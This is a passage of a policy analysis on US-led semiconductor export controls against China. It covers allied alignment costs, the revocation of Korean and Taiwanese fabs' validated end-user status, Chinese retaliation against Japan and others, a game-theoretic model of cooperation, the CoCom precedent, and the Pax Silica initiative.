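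### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

ASML's leaders, including Dassen and Fouquet, argue that restrictions push China to replace Western equipment sooner. They have sales to protect, but others without that interest broadly agree. CSET's 2025 analysis found that the controls had "almost certainly" contributed to rising demand for Chinese tools, and American Affairs (2026) describes an industry forced to catch up quickly.

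Supporters of controls reply that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before the controls began. A government roadmap from 2015 called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, and the state gave Naura $1.3 billion in support in 2021, a year before the main American controls. CSIS adds that China came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment without US export controls to prompt it. McGuire and the House committee argue that denying China the technology works. The committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when American companies expected to deploy over 14 million in the United States alone.

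The two sides are partly answering different questions, because Beijing could have wanted self-sufficiency since 2015 while Chinese fabs kept buying the best foreign machines they could get. CSIS accepts that the controls made both the government and the fabs more interested in local equipment, but points out that this interest doesn't give Chinese toolmakers the ability to build better machines. Since 2022 the controls have also cut those toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. The immersion machine came a year or more after the target date in the 2015 roadmap, which is compatible with either view.

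Comparing lithography with etching cannot show whether controls speed up substitution, because lithography machines are both the most tightly controlled and the hardest to build. A better test would track Chinese toolmakers' share of sales for two machines that are similarly hard to build, only one of them controlled, before and after the rule took effect. If controls speed up substitution, that share should rise faster for the controlled machine.

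The nearest available evidence is mixed. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms raised their world share of one class of chip-testing machines by 24 percentage points, to 69 percent, in a field that the equipment controls mostly don't cover. In 2025, however, they gained ground in most types of chipmaking machines, where the controls apply, and lost ground in testing and packaging.

Researchers could also learn from what buyers do after a control is relaxed. If Chinese fabs returned to Tokyo Electron as soon as licences became available, the control would only have delayed its sales. If they stayed with Naura, the loss would be permanent, although researchers would have to separate the effect of the control from that of Beijing's 50 percent requirement.

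The claim that export controls slow China should be tested by counting the working advanced chips from fabs that rely mainly on Chinese machines, rather than by Chinese toolmakers' market share. Those toolmakers could keep gaining share while the fabs fell further behind TSMC. The controls would then be achieving their security aim while Dutch and Japanese firms still lost customers to new competitors.

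## Partner firms' factories in China and Chinese retaliation

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own factories in China that depend on American chipmaking machines. Export controls can stop them from repairing, enlarging or modernising plants they have already paid for. The Chinese government can add to the cost by withholding materials that partner firms need or by putting duties on what they sell in China.

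### The plants

Most of the output at risk is memory. In China, Samsung and SK Hynix make NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, and SK Hynix also makes DRAM. NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, and more layers generally indicate a more modern plant.

The memory shares in the table are estimates from TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) and *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026). The Nanjing figures come from heise's *Fab in China*.

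| Plant | Product | Share of the company's business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 30–35% of its NAND | 236 layers, with a 286-layer line planned for 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 35–40% of its DRAM | Upgraded from the "1z" generation to the newer "1a" |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 35–40% of its NAND | 192 layers, compared with 321 in South Korea |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic chips | About 2.4% of revenue in 2024 | 16 nanometres and older |

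SK Hynix therefore has far more to lose than TSMC, whose share price hardly moved when the United States withdrew permission for the company's Nanjing factory to import American equipment freely.

### The standing permission and its withdrawal

When the United States restricted equipment exports in October 2022, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver for their Chinese factories. A year later it replaced the waiver with a longer-lasting permission, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This permission came under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, in which a committee of US agencies approves a plant and a list of goods, and any supplier can then ship those goods to the plant without a licence. The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) allowed the companies' plants in Xi'an and Wuxi to receive every item subject to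 US export rules that they needed to make memory chips, except EUV equipment.

In its 2024 annual report, TSMC described Nanjing's VEU status as a permanent authorisation but warned investors that the United States might still end it.

BIS removed the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian fabs from the list with effect from 31 December 2025. In its August announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the permission a "Biden-era loophole" and objected that no US-owned fab had it. Fortune (2025) reported that US officials told TSMC soon afterwards that its Nanjing fab would lose its status too.

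Applying for licences takes firms very little time. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, or 495 hours in total. Waiting for a decision could cost firms much more than applying, because a fab that needs a replacement part may have to leave an expensive machine idle until the licence arrives.

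BIS reduced that risk by granting each company an annual licence. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 in the last days of 2025, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC said its licence "ensures uninterrupted fab operations", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*. The licences let suppliers ship certain equipment up to set quantities, so the plants can keep running, but their owners must reapply every year.

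As of 9 December 2026, the United States had reportedly not yet given Samsung and SK Hynix permission for 2027 (권, 2026, *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*). The MATCH Act's exclusion for existing foreign-owned factories would not remove the need for this permission.

### What the owners can still upgrade

BIS said in August 2025 that it intended to license companies to operate their existing fabs in China, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Samsung nevertheless finished converting its Xi'an fab from 128 to 236 layers in March 2026, three months after the standing permission ended.

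Heavy spending beforehand probably explains much of this. Samsung invested 465 billion won in Xi'an in 2025, 67.5 percent more than in 2024, and SK Hynix doubled its investment in Wuxi to 581 billion won. SK Hynix's equipment purchases for its Chinese plants grew tenfold, and it also sent them some machines from its South Korean factories. Both companies had a strong commercial reason to spend because memory was scarce, and the approaching deadline gave them another. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND; SK hynix Eyes Dalian Upgrade* (2026) cites a Korean report that tighter restrictions may have sped up Samsung's conversion of its Xi'an plant.

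Buying equipment in advance postpones the effect of the no-upgrade policy. Samsung's planned 286-layer line will be an early test, because Samsung must either already have the machines in China or obtain the kind of licence that BIS said it did not intend to grant.

The policy is already affecting SK Hynix's plant in Dalian. The company agreed to buy the plant from Intel in 2020 and has since built a second fab there, which would add 50,000 wafers a month to the existing 100,000. It hoped to start installing equipment in November 2026. But Kessler told the company in late October that the United States did not want more American tools to go to China for upgrades or expansion, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). By 4 December, BIS had neither granted nor formally refused a licence.

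The company therefore has a finished building that it cannot fill with American machines. The cost depends on the market. NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, so 50,000 extra wafers a month are worth less than they would have been early in 2026.

The older technology in the first fab may be the longer-lasting problem. China's leading NAND maker already mass-produces chips with 294 layers, 53 percent more than Dalian's 192. Extra layers take more work but fit more data on each wafer, so Dalian's chips become harder to sell at a profit. SK Hynix also can't simply wind the plant down, because China's competition regulator approved the purchase from Intel on the condition that the company keep up its output of certain storage drives.

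The dispute also affected a much larger project in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York State, funded partly by earnings from an expanded Dalian factory. It dropped the plan in December, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The state governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) treats the Dalian dispute as a conflict between the American aims of attracting chip factories and restricting China.

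Export controls were only part of the reason. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that the NAND slowdown had contributed, and SK Hynix had already shelved a stock market listing that might have helped pay for the plants. Solidigm was also bargaining for the licences, which gave it a motive to make New York sound dependent on Dalian.

TSMC's position is much easier because its Nanjing plant is a very small part of the company. The head of its Chinese business dismissed concerns about supply in December 2025, although TrendForce's *TSMC Dismisses Nanjing Risks as VEU Expires, Flags Global Advanced Capacity* (2025) describes worries that the plant's output could be capped permanently.

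### High-bandwidth memory

US limits on HBM reduce what Samsung and SK Hynix can sell to Chinese chip designers, wherever the two companies make the memory. An annual licence for a factory does not lift those limits, because it covers what goes into the plant, not what the companies sell.

Losing a Chinese order costs a manufacturer little while HBM is scarce, because it can supply Nvidia or AMD instead. It can also use the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, since HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. Chinese customers matter more to a company that is struggling to qualify its newest HBM with the big American buyers. Samsung was in that position in 2024 and for much of 2025, while SK Hynix was Nvidia's main supplier.

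South Korean HBM can still reach China inside other companies' products. The HBM control applies to memory sold separately, and a processor with HBM already in its package falls under the rules for processors. The two South Korean memory makers had little say in BIS's 2025 decision to approve sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, but because the H20 contains HBM, the approval also reopened an indirect market for their memory.

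A long ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China could cost South Korean suppliers more than the orders they lose at first. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT learns to produce good HBM in volume, it will face almost no competition for sales to Chinese AI chip designers, and some of those customers may not return to South Korean suppliers if the ban ends.

### China's countermeasures

China has its own export controls and trade penalties, several of which reach companies in partner economies.

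| Measure | Start | Scope | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences | August 2023 | Exports to every country | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | US buyers | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Exports to every country | In force |
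| Wider rare earth controls | October 2025 | Five more elements, and some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Control and watch lists for Japan | February and June 2026 | Dual-use goods; 40 entities in the June round | In force |
| Deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane | 8 September 2026 | Up to 99.2% of the price | Provisional |

To count any of these as a cost of alignment, a partner government would need to show that its companies suffered because it had aligned with US controls. A measure that affects every country equally would not count, even if US chip policy provoked it.

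The metals ban is clearly connected to chip controls, since China announced it the day after the United States published its HBM and equipment rules in December 2024. But China aimed the ban at American buyers, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that only the ban on military users and uses still applies for now. The older licence requirement affects partner firms directly, though it delays shipments without necessarily stopping them.

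China's controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, have caused more visible disruption. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, days after the United States announced steep new tariffs. Suzuki soon had to pause production of its Swift car in Japan for lack of parts. The pause stemmed from a tariff dispute and would probably have happened even if Japan had never restricted exports of chipmaking equipment.

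The October 2025 controls are more closely tied to chips. China introduced them within two weeks of BIS extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and both governments then suspended their measures. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives 10 January 2027 as the new end date for the Chinese suspension, the same day the American one is due to end. The matching dates suggest that China treats the two suspensions as part of one bargain. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares China's controls on foreign-made goods to the reach of US chip rules. The suspension has spared partner firms most of the effect so far, but they have little influence over the talks that will decide whether it lasts.

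China can also punish companies for obeying foreign law. Under rules from January 2021, its commerce ministry may forbid compliance with a foreign measure that it considers improperly extraterritorial. If a company complies anyway, a Chinese customer that loses business as a result can sue it for compensation in a Chinese court. For example, if the ministry forbade compliance with a US export control, a Chinese customer could sue Samsung for refusing a sale that would break US law. If Samsung lost, the court could seize assets at its factory in Xi'an. The cost of such rules is hard to measure because much of it consists of legal advice and forgone sales.

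In December 2026 China proposed another control that could affect South Korean memory makers, a licence requirement for technology that bonds wafers together to make NAND (Downing, 2026, *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*). Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly arranged to license patents in this field from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The draft rule would not cover finished chips. It would give China some control over a technology in which it leads, whether or not China meant it as retaliation.

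### Japan in 2026

Japan has recently faced broader pressure from China than any other partner. On 29 June 2026 China put 20 Japanese entities on an export control list and another 20 on a watch list, following an earlier round on 24 February.

Chinese exporters may not send dual-use goods to an entity on the control list, and foreign companies may not pass it dual-use goods that originated in China. An exporter supplying a company on the watch list must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. Officials have no deadline for deciding, according to Wang Keju (2026) in *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*.

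Most of the entities Wang names on the control list are military research centres and Mitsubishi defence contractors. The watch list includes Mitsui E&S, an engineering company, and OKI Circuit Technology, which makes circuit boards. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and stop the country from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The September measure is much closer to the chip industry. It covers dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers. Japan is the leading producer of the high-purity gas they need. China accused Japanese suppliers of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Importers must leave a cash deposit with Chinese customs while the investigation continues. At the top rate, a buyer of $1 million worth of the gas must deposit $992,000.

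The buyer in China pays the deposit, so the Japanese supplier loses money only if it cuts its price or the buyer goes elsewhere. Chinese fabs may struggle to replace the purest gas quickly, and would then bear much of the cost. Japan's government was still studying the effect on its companies when the deposits began, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking* (2026).

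### Whether chip controls caused the Japanese measures

The Associated Press links the strain between China and Japan to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's suggestion in November 2025 that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. It describes the dichlorosilane investigation as one of several measures China took against Japan.

The timing supports that explanation. China's first round of listings came about three months after Takaichi's remarks, but more than two and a half years after Japan's main equipment controls took effect and 13 months after Japan announced controls on 21 more items. The choice of military research centres also fits a dispute about defence much better than one about chipmaking equipment.

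The motive for the dichlorosilane duties is less clear. China wants its own suppliers of chip materials, and the duties would help them regardless of what Takaichi said. Resentment of Japan's chip controls could also have influenced the choice of product. China's commerce ministry objected to the controls in January 2025, but that is weak evidence that duties 20 months later were a penalty for them. An offer from Chinese officials to drop the deposits in return for looser Japanese equipment controls would be much stronger evidence.

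China's official reasons don't establish its motive either. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of stores belonging to Lotte, the company that had provided the land, citing fire safety. Few people in South Korea believed them. A dumping case can hide a political motive in the same way, but on present evidence that motive was more likely Taiwan than chips. Any estimate of what chip alignment has cost Japan should therefore exclude the 40 listings and the deposits.

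### The Netherlands and South Korea

The Netherlands restricted exports of immersion lithography machines within weeks of Japan's equipment rules taking effect in 2023, so if China wanted to punish alignment with the US, it had as much reason to act against the Netherlands as against Japan. But the most serious Dutch clash with China was over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, rather than the export controls. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company, saying it feared losing essential technology. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in Europe and Japan soon warned that they could run out of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

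US controls played some part in the Nexperia dispute, because the company's owner was on the Entity List and the new subsidiary rule threatened to cover Nexperia too. But China was responding to the Dutch intervention in the company, which came two years after the first controls on ASML's immersion machines.

By March 2025 South Korea had not used its new power to match US chip controls, which gave China less to retaliate against and may have protected the country from Chinese penalties. Its companies, including SK Hynix, still lost their standing permission for American equipment, because the United States could withdraw it without South Korea's agreement. China aimed its response to that decision at Washington. MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, called the move "driven by selfishness". Lee recounts that the state newspaper Global Times later urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American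 pressure over Dalian.

### Why an unused threat can still deter

A government deciding whether to adopt a control has to weigh what China might do, even if it probably won't:

expected cost of retaliation = chance of retaliation × damage if it happens

Suppose a new control would cost a country's toolmakers €500 million a year in sales, and ministers see a 10 percent chance that China would respond with restrictions costing the country €10 billion. The expected cost of retaliation is €1 billion, twice the annual loss in sales. If China doesn't retaliate, the only recorded loss will be the €500 million, and the ministers' caution will look excessive.

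Retaliation may also hurt people who have no connection to chipmaking equipment. A carmaker short of magnets gains nothing from a tighter rule on lithography machines, but it can lobby against one. When a threat of retaliation works, no penalty is imposed, so counting the penalties that aligned governments have suffered will understate how much the threat matters.

According to Park, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried in 2023 that following Washington could provoke China and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. Japan adopted export controls anyway, but its rule named no country. South Korea has had more reason to hold back, because its firms have large memory-chip plants in China and Lotte has already had stores closed there. US law already blocks many of the same sales, which could also explain South Korea's caution.

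## Whether alignment builds consensus and secures a place in the supply chain

Supporters of alignment accept that partner firms lose sales and partner countries risk Chinese retaliation, but they regard these harms as short-term. They argue that shared controls build an international consensus, which makes later controls easier to agree on and harder to evade. They also argue that countries that align with Washington secure a better place in the AI supply chain. CNAS adds that every country with a technological lead over China would be worse off if China caught up in chipmaking equipment, and calls the lost revenue "real but manageable".

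### Why each supplier would rather sell

Suppose two countries each sell China machines worth 8 a year, and either could supply the whole market. If both restrict their sales, each loses 8 but gains security that it values at 10, so it is better off by 2. If only one restricts, it loses 8 and the other gains 8 by taking over those sales. Neither gains security, because China still gets its machines. If both keep selling, nothing changes.

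| What country A does | A's result if B restricts | A's result if B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | 2 | −8 |
| Sells | 8 | 0 |
| Sells and pays a penalty of 7 | 1 | −7 |

Without a penalty, A does better by selling whether or not B sells, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sell and get 0, although both would prefer 2.

With a penalty of 7 on any country that sells, A does better by restricting if B restricts, getting 2 instead of 1. If B sells, A still does better by selling, getting −7 instead of −8. Joint restriction and joint selling are now both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Each government therefore needs some assurance that the other will restrict, which a common deadline can provide if both believe in it. Only a penalty above 8 would make restriction the better choice whatever the other country does.

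A reward of 7 for restricting would have the same effect on both countries' choices and leave them better off, at American expense. Park similarly recommends that Washington acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

Suppliers also deal with each other year after year. If A breaks the agreement, it might earn 8 in the first year, but B would then start selling again and both would earn 0. Keeping the agreement earns A 2 a year, which adds up to more than 8 by the fifth year. The threat of B selling again deters A only if B can see what A sells and A's ministers care about results five years away.

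All of this depends on the value each country puts on the security gain, set here at 10. With a penalty of 7, joint restriction holds only if both countries value the gain above 9. A country that valued it at 20 would restrict without a penalty if it were confident that the other would too. A country that valued it at 5 would keep selling and accept the penalty. A penalty of 12 would force that country to restrict, but it would end up at −3, worse off than if neither country had restricted. It would be complying without agreeing, and would have good reason to look for a way out of the restrictions.

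Partner governments differ most on the security value of the controls. A war over Taiwan would be much closer to Japan than to the Netherlands. Dutch ministers share the American concern about military users in China, but have shown less interest in keeping China as far behind as possible. Governments also consider costs outside the equipment industry. CSIS warned in spring 2026 that cutting off the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC from ASML's machines would raise memory prices just as Europe was planning to triple its data centre capacity. NAND prices have since fallen, which weakens that objection for now.

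### What held CoCom together

The United States and its allies faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, and they later extended its controls to China. CoCom had no founding treaty and eventually grew to 17 members, including Japan. Members agreed on shared control lists unanimously. A member needed an exception to sell a listed item, and any other member could block it. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's sales.

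In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno explains CoCom's changing strength largely by what Washington wanted from it. The allies supported a "strategic embargo" on goods of clear military value. Except for a few years around the Korean War, they resisted "economic warfare", controls meant to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole. Congress tried to compel them with the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but successive presidents granted exceptions. In 1954 the allies, led by Britain, secured a much shorter list of controlled goods. Three years later Britain dropped the stricter rules that CoCom applied to China, and others followed.

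Mastanduno also found that during the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, mostly so that its own companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. This made it harder for the United States to ask the others for restraint.

Lisa Martin reached a related conclusion in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), which combines statistics on economic sanctions with case studies, including one on CoCom. She found that governments cooperate more readily when the leading country bears real costs itself, because this makes its commitment believable. They also cooperate more when they act through an international institution, because a government that backs out risks its other dealings there.

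Allies may resist export controls when the leading country protects some of its own exports, as they did in 1982 over a Soviet gas pipeline. The Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline by extending US law to American companies' European subsidiaries and to European firms using American technology under licence. American farmers meanwhile kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington withdrew the measures within five months.

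CoCom also left enforcement to its members, and some enforced the controls badly, as the Toshiba Machine case showed in 1987. The members lost their common adversary when the Soviet Union collapsed, and dissolved CoCom in March 1994.

So few firms make the most important chipmaking machines that export controls by a handful of governments can cover almost the entire market, an advantage CoCom didn't have. But these controls put far more of those firms' sales at risk. The Soviet bloc took only a few percent of most CoCom members' exports, whereas China has recently bought around two-fifths of the world's chipmaking equipment.

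The partners also have no standing committee like the one in Paris. According to CSIS, BIS has restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments, and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. Under Martin's theory, these gaps are a serious weakness that a tougher penalty would not fix.

### The record since 2023

The number of controls suggests a growing consensus. Japan and the Netherlands have repeatedly widened the equipment controls they adopted in 2023, and Germany has added some of its own. Successive Dutch governments kept their country's policy, and the EU then extended part of the Dutch policy to member states that make no lithography machines and had probably faced little American pressure to control them.

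Partner governments may have adopted these measures because they agree with them or because they fear the consequences of refusing. Proposing a control before Washington did, or keeping one after Washington had lost interest in it, would be good evidence of agreement. The Dutch, Japanese and German controls all came after American requests or rules, and so far Washington has not lost interest in any of them.

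The steps the partners have declined to take are more informative. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has published a presumption of denial or a general control on repairs by its own engineers, and by March 2025 South Korea had not used its new power to match US chip controls. Legal limits explain some of this, but not Dutch licensing policy, which ministers could change without a new law. In Mastanduno's terms, the partners have accepted a strategic embargo on the most advanced equipment and resisted anything that looks like economic warfare. This consensus is real but narrower than the MATCH Act's sponsors want.

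### Pax Silica

Washington's main effort to broaden the consensus is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. Its founding members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. The National (2026) reported that the initiative had 24 members by late June 2026. Taiwan has supported it without signing.

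The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage efforts" to work together on technologies ranging from minerals to AI models, and they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On export controls, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own. CEPA's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China* criticises the vague commitments and the unclear criteria for membership. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as mainly a political signal that creates no new policy on semiconductors.

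In November 2026, ten governments went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which treats the security of AI technology and the infrastructure behind it as a shared responsibility. The signatories are Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The table's financial details come from Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

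| Commitment or plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund of $250 million, announced in March 2026 | No public record found of how much Congress has provided or the State Department has spent |
| "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama, with up to $50 million | Applications closed on 20 August; no award identified by 17 November |
| Five working groups, one of them on technology security | Proposed in the November declaration |
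| Common control list | None |
| Binding limits on exports to China | None |

The fund is also small compared with the losses it would have to offset. Its $250 million (about €210 million) is roughly a tenth of what ASML alone would lose in one year under the low estimate for an immersion ban, if it resold half the affected machines. The State Department intends the money for minerals, factories and infrastructure, so toolmakers could not count on any of it as compensation.

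The Netherlands attended Pax Silica's founding summit but did not sign. It had signalled early that it wanted to join, but waited until the EU was ready, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, signed in Washington in June 2026 and used the same trip to lobby against the MATCH Act. "If cooperation becomes cooperation by force, that's undesirable from our point of view," he said. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) notes that membership imposes no financial obligations or binding restrictions. The signature therefore shows that the Dutch government wants to talk to Washington about supply chains, but it is weak evidence that the government accepts American controls.

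The EU signed the next day, after months of argument among its members. France had delayed the decision because it feared a US-centred system that would mainly serve American interests, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. France also called the pact "colonisation", according to the headline of The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The doubters could accept the text partly because it was not legally binding and left the EU's regulatory autonomy intact.

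By November the disagreement was public again. Before the San Francisco meeting, EU governments complained of vague definitions, objected to the American use of "superintelligence" and worried about their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). No EU country was among the ten original signatories. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week. That month the Dutch cabinet also called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable.

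Pax Silica has attracted members, but joining requires almost nothing of them, so its growth is weak evidence that they would give up sales in China. The working group on technology security could become more important than the declarations. If officials met there regularly and compared their licence decisions, each government could see whether the others were also restricting exports, an assurance the two suppliers in the invented example lack.

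### American chip sales to China

Partner governments are also watching what American companies sell. In December 2025, the month Pax Silica began, the United States decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, defended chip exports as he introduced the initiative, saying that winning the AI race required "the best innovation and the most diffusion", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

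The US government granted licences for the H200 in May 2026, but sales of the chip in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Dutch and Japanese ministers may still reasonably ask why their toolmakers should give up far larger sums to deny China computing power that Nvidia is allowed to supply.

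Even CNAS, which wants the MATCH Act to pass, calls this "a hard ask". Its analysts argue that export controls look negotiable when the administration is open to business with China while Congress considers bills like the MATCH Act. They say Washington should tighten its own chip controls to win real support. Park also thinks that disagreements within the administration over the H20 have made American policy less credible.

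If American chips reach China anyway, blocking sales of chipmaking machines brings less security. In the invented example, a partner that valued the security gain at 10 might now value it at 8.5, below the 9 needed for a penalty of 7 to sustain joint restriction. Martin's theory also suggests that the chip sales make cooperation harder to sustain. When the United States imposed controls alone in October 2022, at considerable cost to its own toolmakers, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join within four months. By allowing the chip sales, the United States signals that it is less willing to bear such costs.

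When the US sells China older chips but withholds the machines that make them, the American company keeps its Chinese customers while the Dutch one loses some of its own. American officials do have a coherent defense of this policy. Real Instituto Elcano describes it as selling older chips while keeping a lead of about 18 months, so that the revenue helps pay for the next generation. Withholding the machines but not the chips can also make sense because the machines last longer.

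The timing is consistent with the claim that American chip sales to China have made partners less willing to add export controls, but it does not prove it. Japan announced its last large addition to its equipment controls in January 2025 and the Netherlands introduced its own that April, both before BIS approved the H20 that August. The slowdown has other plausible causes, including American tariffs and, as CSIS notes, repeated presidential threats to invade a NATO ally. The partners may also have had fewer obvious machines left to control. Dutch ministers have based their public objections mainly on sovereignty and the cost to ASML. American chip sales probably make it harder for them to defend new controls at home, but the sales are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

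### What partners have gained in the supply chain

Supporters of alignment expect partner countries to gain access to American chips and parts, more investment, trusted-supplier status and influence over the rules. Real Instituto Elcano describes a division between "allies", which help build the supply chain, and "clients", which only buy from it. It expects allies to get priority in a disruption, though the founding declaration does not guarantee this.

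Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies can already buy American AI chips almost freely, more because their countries are longtime US allies than because of those countries' controls on chipmaking equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put South Korea in the same top tier as the Netherlands and Japan, although South Korea had not matched American chip controls.

Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee exemption from US export controls, as Singapore's case shows. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, a new BIS rule took effect, requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had observed in March that Pax Silica's promise of access came with no licensing requirement "yet". BIS may still approve many shipments.

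The United Arab Emirates is better evidence for the argument. The Diffusion Rule had placed it in the second tier, and Real Instituto Elcano links its seat in Pax Silica to clear steps away from Chinese technology. It makes no lithography machines, so a chokepoint in equipment cannot explain the seat. It has energy and a great deal of capital, which the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* identifies as its contribution to the group. The group probably wanted the Emirates for its money and was willing to admit it because of its alignment.

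Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission would ask the United States to confirm that EU countries could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The request mattered because the Diffusion Rule would have limited sales to some EU members, including Poland. The EU has also agreed to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, so American companies profit from this access too.

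The clearest gain from alignment is relief from export rules that the United States itself imposed. The Netherlands regained the power to decide on exports of two older ASML models by adding them to its control list in 2024. Japan is also exempt from the US equipment rules of December 2024, while South Korea is not. Both countries have valuable chip technology and belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but only Japan had adopted equipment controls by then. This suggests that alignment mattered, though BIS also exempted many countries with no comparable controls.

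There is much less evidence that alignment attracts new investment. Japan has attracted large chip projects, but the best known began before its government aligned with Washington. TSMC announced its first Japanese factory in 2021, with support from Japanese subsidies. Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker, agreed to develop 2-nanometre chips with IBM in December 2022, a month before negotiators reached the understanding on equipment controls. Japan's subsidies and its existing strength in materials and machines better explain both projects, though closer political ties may have helped the IBM deal.

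Partner firms have not received formal status as preferred suppliers either. According to the Atlantic Council, Pax Silica members can get "concierge" help to buy American AI products, but foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the American programme that packages such products for export, which leaves partners mainly as customers. American chipmakers buy EUV machines from ASML because no other company makes them. Dutch cooperation has not spared ASML from suspicion. IO+ reports that, the week before the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington feared one of the company's most advanced machines had reached China. ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

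A few partners have a say in the rules, and their influence seems to come from their technology. The Netherlands and Japan negotiated the 2023 understanding because their companies made machines that China needed. American officials kept courting the Netherlands after it declined to sign the founding declaration, and Sjoerdsma could argue his case to Lutnick and members of Congress. Malaysia has no comparable technology, and in November 2026 it had to ask Washington to explain rules that already applied to it.

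Partners have a say but have not been able to write the rules. Baumgartner's later drafts gave them more time and required officials to consult them, but nobody has shown that partner lobbying caused those changes, and the threat of US controls remained. Julia Hess of Interface, a Berlin think tank, said in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* that Washington was also pressing the EU to relax its own regulation in return for membership of Pax Silica.

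### Strategic indispensability

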